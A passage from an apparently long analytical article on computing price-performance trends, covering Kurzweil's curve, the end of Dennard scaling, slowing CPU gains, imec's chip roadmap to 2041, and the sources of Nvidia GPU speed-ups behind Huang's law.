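Arguably, the slow decades made the fast ones possible. Herman Hollerith's machines counted the 1890 US census using punched cards, an idea that came indirectly from the Jacquard loom of 1804, which used them to control weaving. Hollerith's company later became part of IBM. Charles Babbage also designed a programmable digital computer in the nineteenth century, though nobody built it in his lifetime. But laying this kind of groundwork is different from small gains multiplying into a large one. Price-performance had hardly moved by 1940, and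 nothing in its rate of growth suggested the rapid gains that followed.

### Kurzweil's single curve

Kurzweil sees the same history as one continuous trend. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he says that electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors brought exponential growth to computing before the chip did. When he plotted computers since the 1890 census on a logarithmic graph, he saw "a smooth progression for 110 years".

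He also thinks the growth is speeding up. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he writes that the price-performance of computing took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year by 2004. He calls this a second level of exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, derives this double exponential from the calculations per second that $1,000 buys.

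If Kurzweil's doubling times are right, price-performance rose at least 10,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, far above any other estimate. The caption to Moravec's chart of 150 computers (*Figure from ROBOT*, 1998) gives a thousandfold gain in speed over hand calculation by 1940. Nordhaus finds that the best machines before World War II were only 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation.

The disagreement could be partly about what counts as cost. Moravec's chart shows the speed that $1,000 of computer buys, which seems to leave out the operator's wages. But leaving out wages does not produce a gain of thousands of times. In Nordhaus's list, the pre-1942 machine with the most calculations per dollar of purchase price is the Victor Model 110, a $100 adding machine from 1919. It gave only about five times as many per dollar as the Burroughs of 1905.

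Moravec's numbers matter because many later studies reuse them. The research group AI Impacts compared four long-run datasets in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) and found that two drew heavily on Moravec's. One was from the first version of Nordhaus's study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001). The other was Lila Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser's extension of data that the researchers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had collected, largely from Moravec. Nordhaus later wrote that Moravec's data had little documentation and some errors, and began checking every figure against original sources.

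The datasets show similar growth since the 1940s. AI Impacts reports that the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys rose tenfold about every five years in both Moravec-based datasets, and every 5.6 years in one by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that does not appear to use Moravec's data. These are doubling times of 1.5 to 1.7 years. The two Moravec-based datasets disagree about the period before the 1940s. Rieber and Muehlhauser's figures show a 250-fold gain over 48 years, while Nordhaus's show a decline. AI Impacts calls growth in this period "ambiguous and small". Even the 250-fold gain implies a doubling time of six years, twice as long as Kurzweil's.

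Growth was also uneven after the war. From 1945 to 1985, the gain in price-performance shrank from each decade to the next. No single drop is statistically significant, but someone fitting a curve in 1985 would have had good reason to forecast a continuing slowdown. Instead, the next decade was the fastest in the record. Sandberg and Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they and Nordhaus both used data compiled by John McCallum. Nordhaus could not find the cause. Price-performance grew more slowly from 1975 to 1985 than in the two decades before chips mattered, even though the number of transistors on a chip was still rising fast.

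Kurzweil's explanation, that a new technology takes over as each old one reaches its limits, fits part of the record well. Progress was almost unbroken as computers moved from tubes to transistors to chips. The move to relays fits less well, because relay machines were faster than mechanical ones but often no cheaper per calculation. The timing is uneven too. Mechanical calculators had no serious rival for about three centuries, and then relays, tubes and transistors all arrived within about 20 years. And the acceleration after 1985 happened within one technology, the microprocessor, which dates from 1971.

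Four changes of technology are also too few to show that the next one will succeed. If each had a one-in-five chance of failing, all four would still succeed about 41 percent of the time.

### Exponential or faster

Kurzweil is right that a single exponential does not fit the whole history. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the exponential against a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. They used Koh and Magee's data on computing, data storage and data transmission, which gave them six measures, five of them going back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the machines that set a new record. Their curve belongs to the same family as the one Groth and colleagues used for slowing economies, but has a negative damping coefficient. It fitted all six measures significantly better than an exponential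 did.

Taken literally, this curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible. Nagy and colleagues therefore compared it with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a pair of ordinary exponentials, the second of which takes over at a break and grows faster. They scored each curve on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the first curve on five of the six measures, while the double exponential scored worse than the first curve on four. The differences were too small to show which curve was best.

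All three curves fit because they allow for slow early growth and faster later growth. Their forecasts differ because growth that sped up once, in the 1940s, need not speed up again. Nagy and colleagues do not interpret their break points as technological revolutions, and they expect the two-part curve to predict poorly because a trend that changed once can change again. That is a good reason to distrust any long extrapolation, but it is not evidence of steady acceleration. The problems with Moravec's data also favour a break, because if his figures overstate progress before the war, growth was slower until the 1940s and then sped up more sharply.

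Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, extends Kurzweil's chart with a graphics card from 2023 and calculates a current doubling time of 0.93 years. If the acceleration continued, price-performance would rise about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold on an ordinary exponential. The author fitted the curve by eye and calls both numbers rough. A former chip designer replied in the comments that the last three 100-fold gains had taken six, nine and eleven years. On an accelerating curve, each gain should have taken less time than the one before, though the chip designer's figures come from a Wikipedia list of prices that AI Impacts considers dubious.

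## General-purpose processors and the slowing of Moore's Law

Nordhaus's record ends in 2006, with price-performance doubling about every 1.1 years. By then most computers ran on general-purpose processors, or CPUs, which can run any program and still do most of the processing in personal computers. Shrinking transistors used to make CPUs faster almost automatically, but that has since stopped, and the number of transistors on a CPU has grown more slowly. CPUs therefore show directly how computing power changed as Moore's Law weakened.

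### Dennard scaling

Gates and wires on a chip hold a little electric charge, and a chip uses power mainly by filling and emptying them as its transistors switch. The power this takes is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge that the gates and wires hold per volt. Frequency is the number of switching cycles per second, which the chip's clock speed sets.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor. Take a factor of 1.4 (the square root of two), which was typical of one generation of chips:

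- Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4. The area of the gate halves, but its insulating layer gets thinner, which cancels part of the reduction.
- Voltage falls by a factor of 1.4, so voltage² halves.
- Frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4, because a smaller transistor switches sooner.

The power per transistor is therefore multiplied by 1/1.4 × 1/2 × 1.4, which is one half. Each transistor also takes up half the area. So a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors and run them 1.4 times as fast without using more power or getting hotter.

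This rule, now called Dennard scaling, explains how speed could grow faster than transistor counts. Twice the transistors at 1.4 times the frequency gives 2.8 times as many switching operations per second. If a generation takes two years, the number of operations per second doubles every 16 months, close to the 18 months Dave House worked out at Intel.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor leaks a small current even when it is off. To work quickly at a lower supply voltage, it needs a lower threshold, which is the gate voltage at which it turns on. But lowering the threshold increases the leakage, by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts in an ideal transistor at room temperature. The 60 millivolts come from the heat energy of the electrons, so making a transistor of the same kind smaller doesn't reduce them.

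Leakage hardly mattered while it was a tiny part of a chip's power use. By the early 2000s it had become a large part, so designers could no longer lower the threshold voltage much. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts in the 1980s to a little over 1 volt, and they have fallen only slightly since.

With the voltage fixed, the same shrink still cuts capacitance by a factor of 1.4, but a 1.4-fold rise in frequency cancels this, so each transistor uses as much power as before. The same area holds twice as many transistors and therefore produces twice the heat. Even if the frequency stays the same, the chip's power use rises by about 40 percent with each generation.

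*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Clock speeds levelled off soon afterwards. Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971. Its Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 5,000 times as fast, so clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years on average. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, a gain of about 60 percent. At the earlier rate, the gain would have been about 170-fold.

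### More cores and Amdahl's law

Manufacturers still had more transistors with each generation, so they put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. Suppose a designer lowers both the frequency and the voltage of a core by 20 percent, which is possible over a narrow range. Its power falls to 0.8 × 0.8², or about half, so two such cores use about as much power as the original and together do 1.6 times as much work.

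They do so only if the work can be split between them. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the gain from running the rest in parallel. If p is the share of the running time that can be split and n is the number of cores, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a program takes ten minutes on one core, and nine minutes of that work can be split among cores. Ten cores cut the total to 1.9 minutes, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred cores cut it to 1.09 minutes, or 9.2 times as fast. The program will always take more than a minute, however many cores it uses, because the remaining minute of work can't be split.

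Since the mid-2000s, a CPU's speed on a single task and its throughput, the number of tasks it completes in a given time, have improved at different rates. Coyle and Hampton compared both on a standard set of test programs run mainly on business servers. Single-task speed began to grow more slowly around 2005, while throughput kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015.

### What happened to price-performance

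In 2017, AI Impacts reported an early sign of the slowdown. Over the previous 25 years, the computing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years, or doubled about every 1.2 years. For recent hardware, AI Impacts estimated that a tenfold gain was taking 10 to 16 years, or three to five years per doubling.

The estimate comes from graphics chips because they were by then the cheapest source of computing power. AI Impacts used two datasets. One gave each chip's theoretical peak speed and launch price. For the other, AI Impacts used archived copies of the benchmark company PassMark's website to track the chips with the highest measured performance per dollar. That measure doubled every 3.7 years.

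Growth did not slow in either set within the years it covered. The slowdown appears only in comparison with older data on different machines, measured in different ways. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, thought the change of measures probably did not explain the slowdown, but called the finding tentative and the figures "a real mess". Errors of a factor of ten hardly matter to a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, but they can hide changes in the last few years.

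Coyle and Hampton's data come from CPUs. They extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching test scores with the release prices of the chips. They measured throughput and single-task speed separately, for whole-number arithmetic and for arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Their rates are logarithms to base ten, although the paper labels them as percentages, and they convert into these doubling times for price-performance:

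| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, throughput | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Whole numbers, single task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Fractional numbers, throughput | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Fractional numbers, single task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | Cost rose |
| Average rate of the four | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

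At the average rate, price-performance rose about ninefold from 2000 to 2005, then about a further tenfold from 2005 to 2022. Had the earlier rate continued, the total gain from 2000 to 2022 would have been about 19,000-fold instead of just over 90-fold.

In Coyle and Hampton's figures, the cost of computing fell half as fast after 2005, when Dennard scaling ended, as it had before. They state that the slowdown began only in the mid-2010s, which fits their results for throughput but not for cost. They chose 2005 and 2015 as break points in advance, the first because of Dennard scaling and the second to space the periods roughly equally, so their method could not find the exact date of a slowdown.

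The average for the last period is also less reliable than the others. It depends heavily on one measure, single-task speed with fractional numbers, whose cost rose by about 15 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised the price of chips good at this arithmetic, and that pandemic shortages may have raised it further. Without that measure, the doubling times for the three periods are 1.4, 3.3 and 7.7 years.

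Those three figures roughly fit a path on which the growth rate halves about every six and a half years. If it kept halving, the price-performance of CPUs would never rise much above twice its 2018 or 2019 level. But three averages are too few to distinguish that path from one on which price-performance grows without limit, with each doubling taking longer than the last.

### Why the measures disagree

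The measured rate of improvement depends most on the choice of chip. Coyle and Hampton found that the price-performance of GPUs doubled every 3.7 years after 2015, far faster than that of CPUs. When they combined the two kinds of chip in a single index, the result depended on how much computing they assumed GPUs were doing. The combined doubling time after 2015 was 16 years if GPUs did 5 percent of computing by 2022, and 3.6 years if they did half.

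Studies also differ in which products they follow. AI Impacts tracked the best bargains available at each date, which suits a buyer who will switch to whatever is cheapest. Coyle and Hampton fitted a trend to all the systems in their sample, most of them servers, so the trend is weak evidence about phones or personal computers. They took some prices from records of online shops. For machines with several processors, they multiplied the price of one chip by the number of processors, which probably overstates the cost.

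The official US producer price index for chips misses most of the slowdown because it never captured the fast growth that came before. Between 2000 and 2005, the index fell at a rate that would halve prices in 11 or 12 years, while Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of CPU computing was halving in a year and a half. After 2015, the two rates were statistically indistinguishable.

Despite these disagreements, every set of CPU data shows slower growth after 2005 than before, though performance still grew on most measures. The slowdown varies by task and is worst for a single task that cannot be split between cores.

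### Transistor counts up to 2025

Growth in the number of transistors on a CPU has slowed, though less than growth in price-performance. In October 2026 the energy and computing researcher Jonathan Koomey presented the first results from a processor database he has been building with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) writes that these data confirm that Moore's Law is slowing. His graph compares the average number of transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years. Koomey planned to release the database at a supercomputing conference in November 2026, and MIT intends it to cover GPUs and more specialised chips as well.

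Koomey's result is compatible with Our World in Data's finding that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for half a century. He takes the geometric mean of the CPUs released each year, so his figure describes a typical product. A graph of the largest chips can stay on the old trend for longer because a manufacturer can always build a few very big, expensive ones.

### What the industry expects by 2041

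The Belgian research institute imec develops manufacturing methods with the large chip makers and publishes a roadmap of future chip generations. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains the May 2026 version, which runs from the current "2 nanometre" generation, N2, to A2 in about 2041. The names are marketing labels, and nothing on an N2 chip measures 2 nanometres.

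Gate pitch and cell height are the two physical dimensions that determine how densely a chip can be packed. Cells are the small standard circuits from which engineers assemble a chip. Gate pitch, the distance from the centre of one transistor's gate to the centre of the next, largely sets a cell's width, so multiplying it by the cell's height gives the cell's approximate area. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) provides the figures for the generations between N2 and A3.

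| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

If imec's roadmap is right, density will rise about 3.2-fold in 12 years, doubling every seven years. Moore's Law would give a 64-fold increase over the same period. At imec's rate, density would still rise about 140-fold in half a century, but the roadmap extends only to 2041.

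Very little of the gain comes from moving transistors closer together. *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016) reported an industry forecast that further shrinking would no longer be economical by 2021, and that manufacturers would stack transistors instead. The date was too early, but the description fits imec's plan. The gate pitch falls by less than a fifth in 12 years and stays at about 42 nanometres from A10, around 2030, until A5. Most of the gain comes from shorter cells. To make the shortest ones, imec plans to stack the two types of transistor that a circuit needs instead of placing them side by side, a design called the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET.

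Imec's expected date for CFET has slipped repeatedly. In *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap*, imec expected it towards the end of the 2020s. By mid-2026 it was aiming for about 2033. In November 2026 its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, put commercial use at 2036, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bits&Chips described an earlier roadmap that had the A2 generation arriving in 2036, five years earlier than currently planned.

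CFETs still need much development before they can be used in commercial processors. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes a new way of connecting the lower transistor in each stack from the back of the chip. The method raised the share of working lower transistors on test chips from 45 to 85 percent, but a commercial processor needs nearly all of its billions of transistors to work. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, has demonstrated a CFET circuit of about a thousand transistors.

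Other forms of stacking are further along. In June 2026, IBM presented an experimental chip with 100 billion transistors (Greene, 2026, *'This is the next jump in technology'*), and it says production could begin within five years. Huawei already sells a phone processor with folded layers of circuits, and 快科技 reports that this raised its transistor density by 53.5 percent, or about 60 percent of one doubling. Chip makers can also bond complete layers of circuitry on top of each other, which imec expects to become common after 2030. This could increase the number of transistors in a package faster than the table suggests. But manufacturers still have to make every layer, so stacking saves space without necessarily making each transistor cheaper.

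### The cost of a transistor

Moore's 1965 forecast began with the cost of each component, and by that standard Moore's Law weakened well before transistor counts did.

In *AI Chips*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann (2020) estimated what a contract manufacturer would charge for a chip with the same number of transistors on successive processes. The chip would have cost about $2,400 on the leading process of 2004 and $450 on that of 2011, so the price halved about every three years. The price then took nine years to halve again, reaching about $240 in 2020. The last step, from the 7-nanometre process to the 5-nanometre one, did not lower the price.

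Transistor density kept rising during those years, but so did the cost of making each silicon wafer. A wafer from the 5-nanometre process cost nearly six times as much as one from the 28-nanometre process of 2011, which offset most of the benefit of fitting more transistors on it. In an article on its long-term plans, imec lists cost among the barriers facing the industry and describes it as "exploding".

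If transistors stop getting cheaper, buyers can get more speed for the same money only when designers do more with each transistor. Shrinking transistors further would still save energy and space, and manufacturers could still sell larger chips to customers willing to pay more. The doubling times for CPUs since 2015 are about what one would expect if transistors had stopped getting cheaper.

### Better software and chip design

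Computers may be able to do much more with each transistor. Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the top*, argue that software, algorithms and chip design can replace much of the gain that shrinking transistors used to provide. For decades, programmers had little reason to make programs efficient, since a faster computer would soon arrive, so they focused on writing software quickly. Leiserson and colleagues think much of the computing power this wasted can be recovered.

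"There's Plenty of Room at the Top" uses the example of a program that multiplies two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns. The researchers first wrote it in Python, a popular and convenient language, and then improved it step by step on the same 18-core computer.

| Version of the program | Running time | Speed-up over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | 1 |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11 |
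| C | 9 minutes | 47 |
| C on all the cores | 70 seconds | 366 |
| Reordered to keep data in fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 6,727 |
| With instructions that process several numbers at once | 1.1 seconds | 23,224 |
| With those instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 62,806 |

A gain of nearly 63,000-fold equals about 16 doublings, or 32 years of Moore's Law, without any new hardware. But the final version already reached about 40 percent of the computer's theoretical peak speed. That leaves room for at most another 2.5-fold gain on that machine, little more than one doubling, unless someone finds a method that needs fewer operations.

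The example is also unusually favourable. Multiplying tables of numbers splits almost perfectly between cores, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup only slightly, but many programs are harder to split. Most people who multiply large tables already use routines that experts have tuned, so they did not have seven hours to save. Several of the steps also rely on cores and special instructions that came from Moore's Law. The steps put more of the computer's rated speed to use, but they do not change its rated speed per dollar.

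Leiserson and colleagues expect gains of this kind to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns as programmers explore each calculation more thoroughly. Smaller transistors helped almost every program at once, with no effort from users, but someone has to find a better algorithm for each kind of problem. The work is most likely to pay in large products such as browsers, databases and processors, where one company controls the whole product and can recover the expense.

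Chip designers can speed up some programs but not others. They can simplify cores and fit more of them on a chip, which helps programs that run in parallel. They can also build circuits for a narrow range of tasks, such as the matrix arithmetic used in AI, but other programs gain nothing from those circuits.

Thompson, who co-wrote the paper, has since told MIT News that other kinds of innovation can make up for some of the slowdown, but that in many fields nothing else will match the large gains from Moore's Law. His team studied five uses of computing, including weather forecasting, oil exploration and the prediction of protein shapes, and attributed between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in each to greater computing power.

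Weather forecasting shows why a slower rate matters in such fields. Ten times as much computing improves a temperature forecast three days ahead by about a third of a degree. If CPU price-performance grew as fast as it did from 2000 to 2005, a forecasting service with a fixed CPU budget could buy that improvement every five years. At the average rate from 2005 to 2015, it would wait 11 years, and at the average rate since 2015, about 70. In practice, forecasters have also bought bigger machines and rewritten their models to use them, which is how their use of computing grew a trillionfold.

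Coyle and Hampton reach a different conclusion about the economy as a whole. They think a lack of computing power does not hold back productivity at all, and that most firms lack the skills and organisation to use what they can already buy. For those firms, a doubling time of 20 years may do very little harm.

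## AI chips since 2007

CPUs improved more slowly after 2005, but Nvidia's fastest datacenter GPUs, which are now used to run AI, have gained speed almost as quickly as Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

Nvidia first designed GPUs to draw graphics for games. It released its first datacenter model, the Tesla C870, in 2007. GPUs suit AI because most of the work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and thousands of small cores can share that work.

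### Eighteen years of datacenter GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, from the C870 to the B300 of 2025. They chose Nvidia because it has more than 90 percent of the market. They took each chip's peak speed from Nvidia's documents where they could, and fitted an exponential trend to each measure.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain in 18 years at that rate |
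|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years | 6,100-fold |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years | 1,750-fold |
| Launch price | 15% | 5 years | 12-fold |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2 years | 470-fold |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years | 135-fold |
| Power use | 4.6% | 15 years | 2.2-fold |

At 16 bits, speed per dollar therefore kept pace with Moore's Law. The prices are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them for inflation of roughly 2.5 percent a year raises the annual growth in speed per dollar to about 44 percent.

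The 16-bit speed of each year's fastest GPU grew by 69 percent a year, but its price rose by 23 percent a year, so its speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly than that of GPUs overall.

The prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia seldom publishes a list price for these chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar calculations.

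The speed trends also mix number formats. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the 16-bit trend uses 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips. From 2020, the 32-bit trend includes a format called TensorFloat-32, which despite its name uses only 19 bits.

Scientific computing gained much less. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, and 64-bit speed grew by only 20 to 40 percent a year, depending on the type of GPU. On Nvidia's top chips it has fallen since 2022, because the company now uses the space on the chip for AI arithmetic. AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. In November 2026 Nvidia introduced a separate chip for scientific work (Deutscher 2026, *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*). The growth of 62 percent a year therefore applies to AI arithmetic and not to scientific work such as weather forecasting.

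Earlier studies found slower growth, even for AI. Epoch AI estimated that 16-bit speed grew 36 percent a year and speed per dollar 30 percent. Its study covered 170 devices from many makers and measured ordinary and matrix circuits separately, so the trend excluded the jump from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues include that jump because both kinds of circuit compete for the same silicon. Their figure better describes what AI developers gained, but a forecast based on it assumes more jumps of this size.

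### What a dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much performance companies got for all the money they spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Because it is based on total spending, it avoids giving a rarely used chip as much weight as a bestseller, as counting every GPU model equally does.

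To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers:

bit-weighted performance = operations per second × bits per number

The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so the measure removes most of the gain from shorter numbers. If a chip handles several formats, its highest score counts. The US uses the same measure in its export rules to decide which chips companies may sell abroad.

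Performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year after inflation (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45 percent, close to the 41 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over a much longer period.

Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. It rose only 6 percent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the spending went on a single Nvidia model, the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Because the three years of data contain only one big jump, the growth rate depends on where the period begins and ends. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year.

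Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, with its P100, from 2016. The GB300 has about 200 times the bit-weighted performance and costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars. Based on Epoch AI's unrounded figures, performance per dollar rose 37-fold, which is 5.2 doublings, or one every 1.7 years.

Some of this gain still comes from using shorter numbers. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the closely related B300 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Its 4-bit speed is thus about three times its 8-bit speed instead of twice, which raises its score by about half. Without that increase, the gain per dollar since the P100 would be about 24-fold, a doubling every two years.

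Performance per dollar is hard to compare between makers. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much as the GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Competition could narrow that margin and make AI chips cheaper without any technical progress, but only as a one-time gain.

### Huang's law taken apart

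At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia gave its own account of this history, a thousandfold gain in eight years. It compared the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second with 20,000 trillion on the B200, a Blackwell chip. This is the best-known form of Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The gain works out to 138 percent a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

The B200's figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the rated speed. Using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers multiplies the speed by another four. Without these two gains, the B200 performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 130 times as many as the P100.

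Nvidia's published specifications also make it possible to break down that 130-fold gain. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon, and the B200 has 208 billion on about 1,600.

| Source of the gain, P100 to B200 | Factor | Doublings | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More silicon | 2.6 | 1.4 | Yes, but the cost rises with the area |
| Denser transistors | 5.2 | 2.4 | Yes, but more slowly |
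| More 16-bit arithmetic per transistor | 9.7 | 3.3 | Probably not on this scale |
| Shorter numbers, 16 to 4 bits | 4 | 2 | Twice more at most |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1 | Unlikely |
| All together | About 1,050 | About 10 | |

Denser transistors, the source closest to Moore's Law, supplied only about a quarter of the doublings.

**More silicon.** Chip-printing machines can expose only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's GPUs had almost reached that limit by the time of the H100. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon with a fast link. Nvidia also put two on one board in the K80 of 2014, but the connection was slow. Manufacturers can join more pieces in future, but two pieces cost about twice as much to make as one, so joining them raises speed per chip far more than speed per dollar.

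Large chips are also more likely to contain defects, so Nvidia builds in spare cores. The full H100 design has 18,432 cores, but the versions on sale use 16,896 or 14,592, which lets the company switch off faulty ones and still sell the chip.

**Matrix units.** An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added units called Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers. The first version multiplied two four-by-four tables. Each of the result's 16 entries is the sum of four products, so the unit did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. It also used each number four times after fetching it once. That saves circuitry and energy, because fetching numbers and instructions often takes more of both than the arithmetic does.

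The specifications suggest that this kind of gain comes in steps.

| GPU | Year | Transistors | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Speed per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 billion | 19 | 1.2 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 billion | 125 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 billion | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 989 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | 2,500 | 12.0 |

Arithmetic per transistor rose almost fivefold when matrix units arrived and doubled with the H100, but it did not rise from the V100 to the A100 or from the H100 to the B200. Larger matrix units can further reduce the overhead of fetching data, but once most of a chip's work is the arithmetic itself, little overhead is left to remove.

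AI chips can use shorter numbers because AI models tolerate imprecise arithmetic surprisingly well. They need range more than precision. The standard 16-bit format cannot hold a number above 65,504, and values that arise in training sometimes exceed that. An alternative 16-bit format, BF16, keeps fewer significant digits but can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For still shorter formats, designers let a small block of numbers share one scaling factor.

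Nvidia's chips moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers in 2016, to 8-bit numbers with a fractional part in 2022, and to 4-bit numbers in 2024. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Two more halvings would reach one bit, the minimum. Even if models still worked well at one bit and speed doubled with each halving, the total gain would be fourfold, equal to four years of progress at a two-year doubling time.

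**Sparsity.** Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip some of the zeros in a model. Tim Dettmers, a researcher now at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, explained the method in a 2023 guide to buying GPUs. The program divides the model's numbers into groups of four, and at least two in each group must be zero. The chip packs the rest into a table half the size and multiplies that instead, which can double the speed. Dettmers noted that few people trained models this way. Most models do not have zeros in the right places, so developers have to put them there without making the model worse.

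**Newer chips use more power.** The C870 used 171 watts and the B300 uses 1,100. Extra power lets a chip run more circuits at once, but it raises electricity and cooling costs. Most of the gain in speed came from higher speed per watt. For the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt rose by 55 percent a year.

The gain per dollar matters more in the long run, and it can be broken down the same way. The GB300 has 208 billion transistors, like the B200, and costs 5.5 times as much as the P100. A dollar therefore buys about 2.5 times as many transistors as it did in 2016. Multiplying this by the tenfold rise in arithmetic per transistor and the further 1.5-fold gain from fast 4-bit circuits gives Epoch AI's 37-fold gain.

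Transistors per dollar grew 2.5-fold in nine years, doubling about every seven years. If that growth continued but the other sources of improvement ran out, a dollar would buy about 150 times as much AI computing after 50 years. It would buy about 500 million times as much if AI computing per dollar kept growing at its overall pace from 2016 to 2025. The seven-year figure is rough because the price of a GPU also covers memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit.

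Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that their trends will continue at these rates. They describe many of the improvements, including shorter numbers and joined chips, as short-term solutions whose returns may soon diminish.

### Peak speed and real speed

All these figures are peak speeds, based on a clock speed that the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. They also leave out the time circuits spend waiting for data.

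Engineers compare a chip's working speed with its peak speed by calculating utilisation, the arithmetic a model requires each second divided by the chip's peak. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that a chip with a high peak and poor software can run a model more slowly than a chip with a lower peak and good software.

Utilisation is often low. In an announcement that Vladimir Nesov quotes on LessWrong, Meta said it trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model with 8-bit numbers at 390 trillion operations per second per GPU. The H100s it used have an 8-bit peak of almost 2,000 trillion, so utilisation was about 20 percent. Their 16-bit peak is half as high, so a 16-bit program at 40 percent utilisation would have been just as fast. The Information reported that Elon Musk's xAI reached only around 11 percent across about 500,000 GPUs. At 20 percent, 275,000 of them could have done the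 same work.

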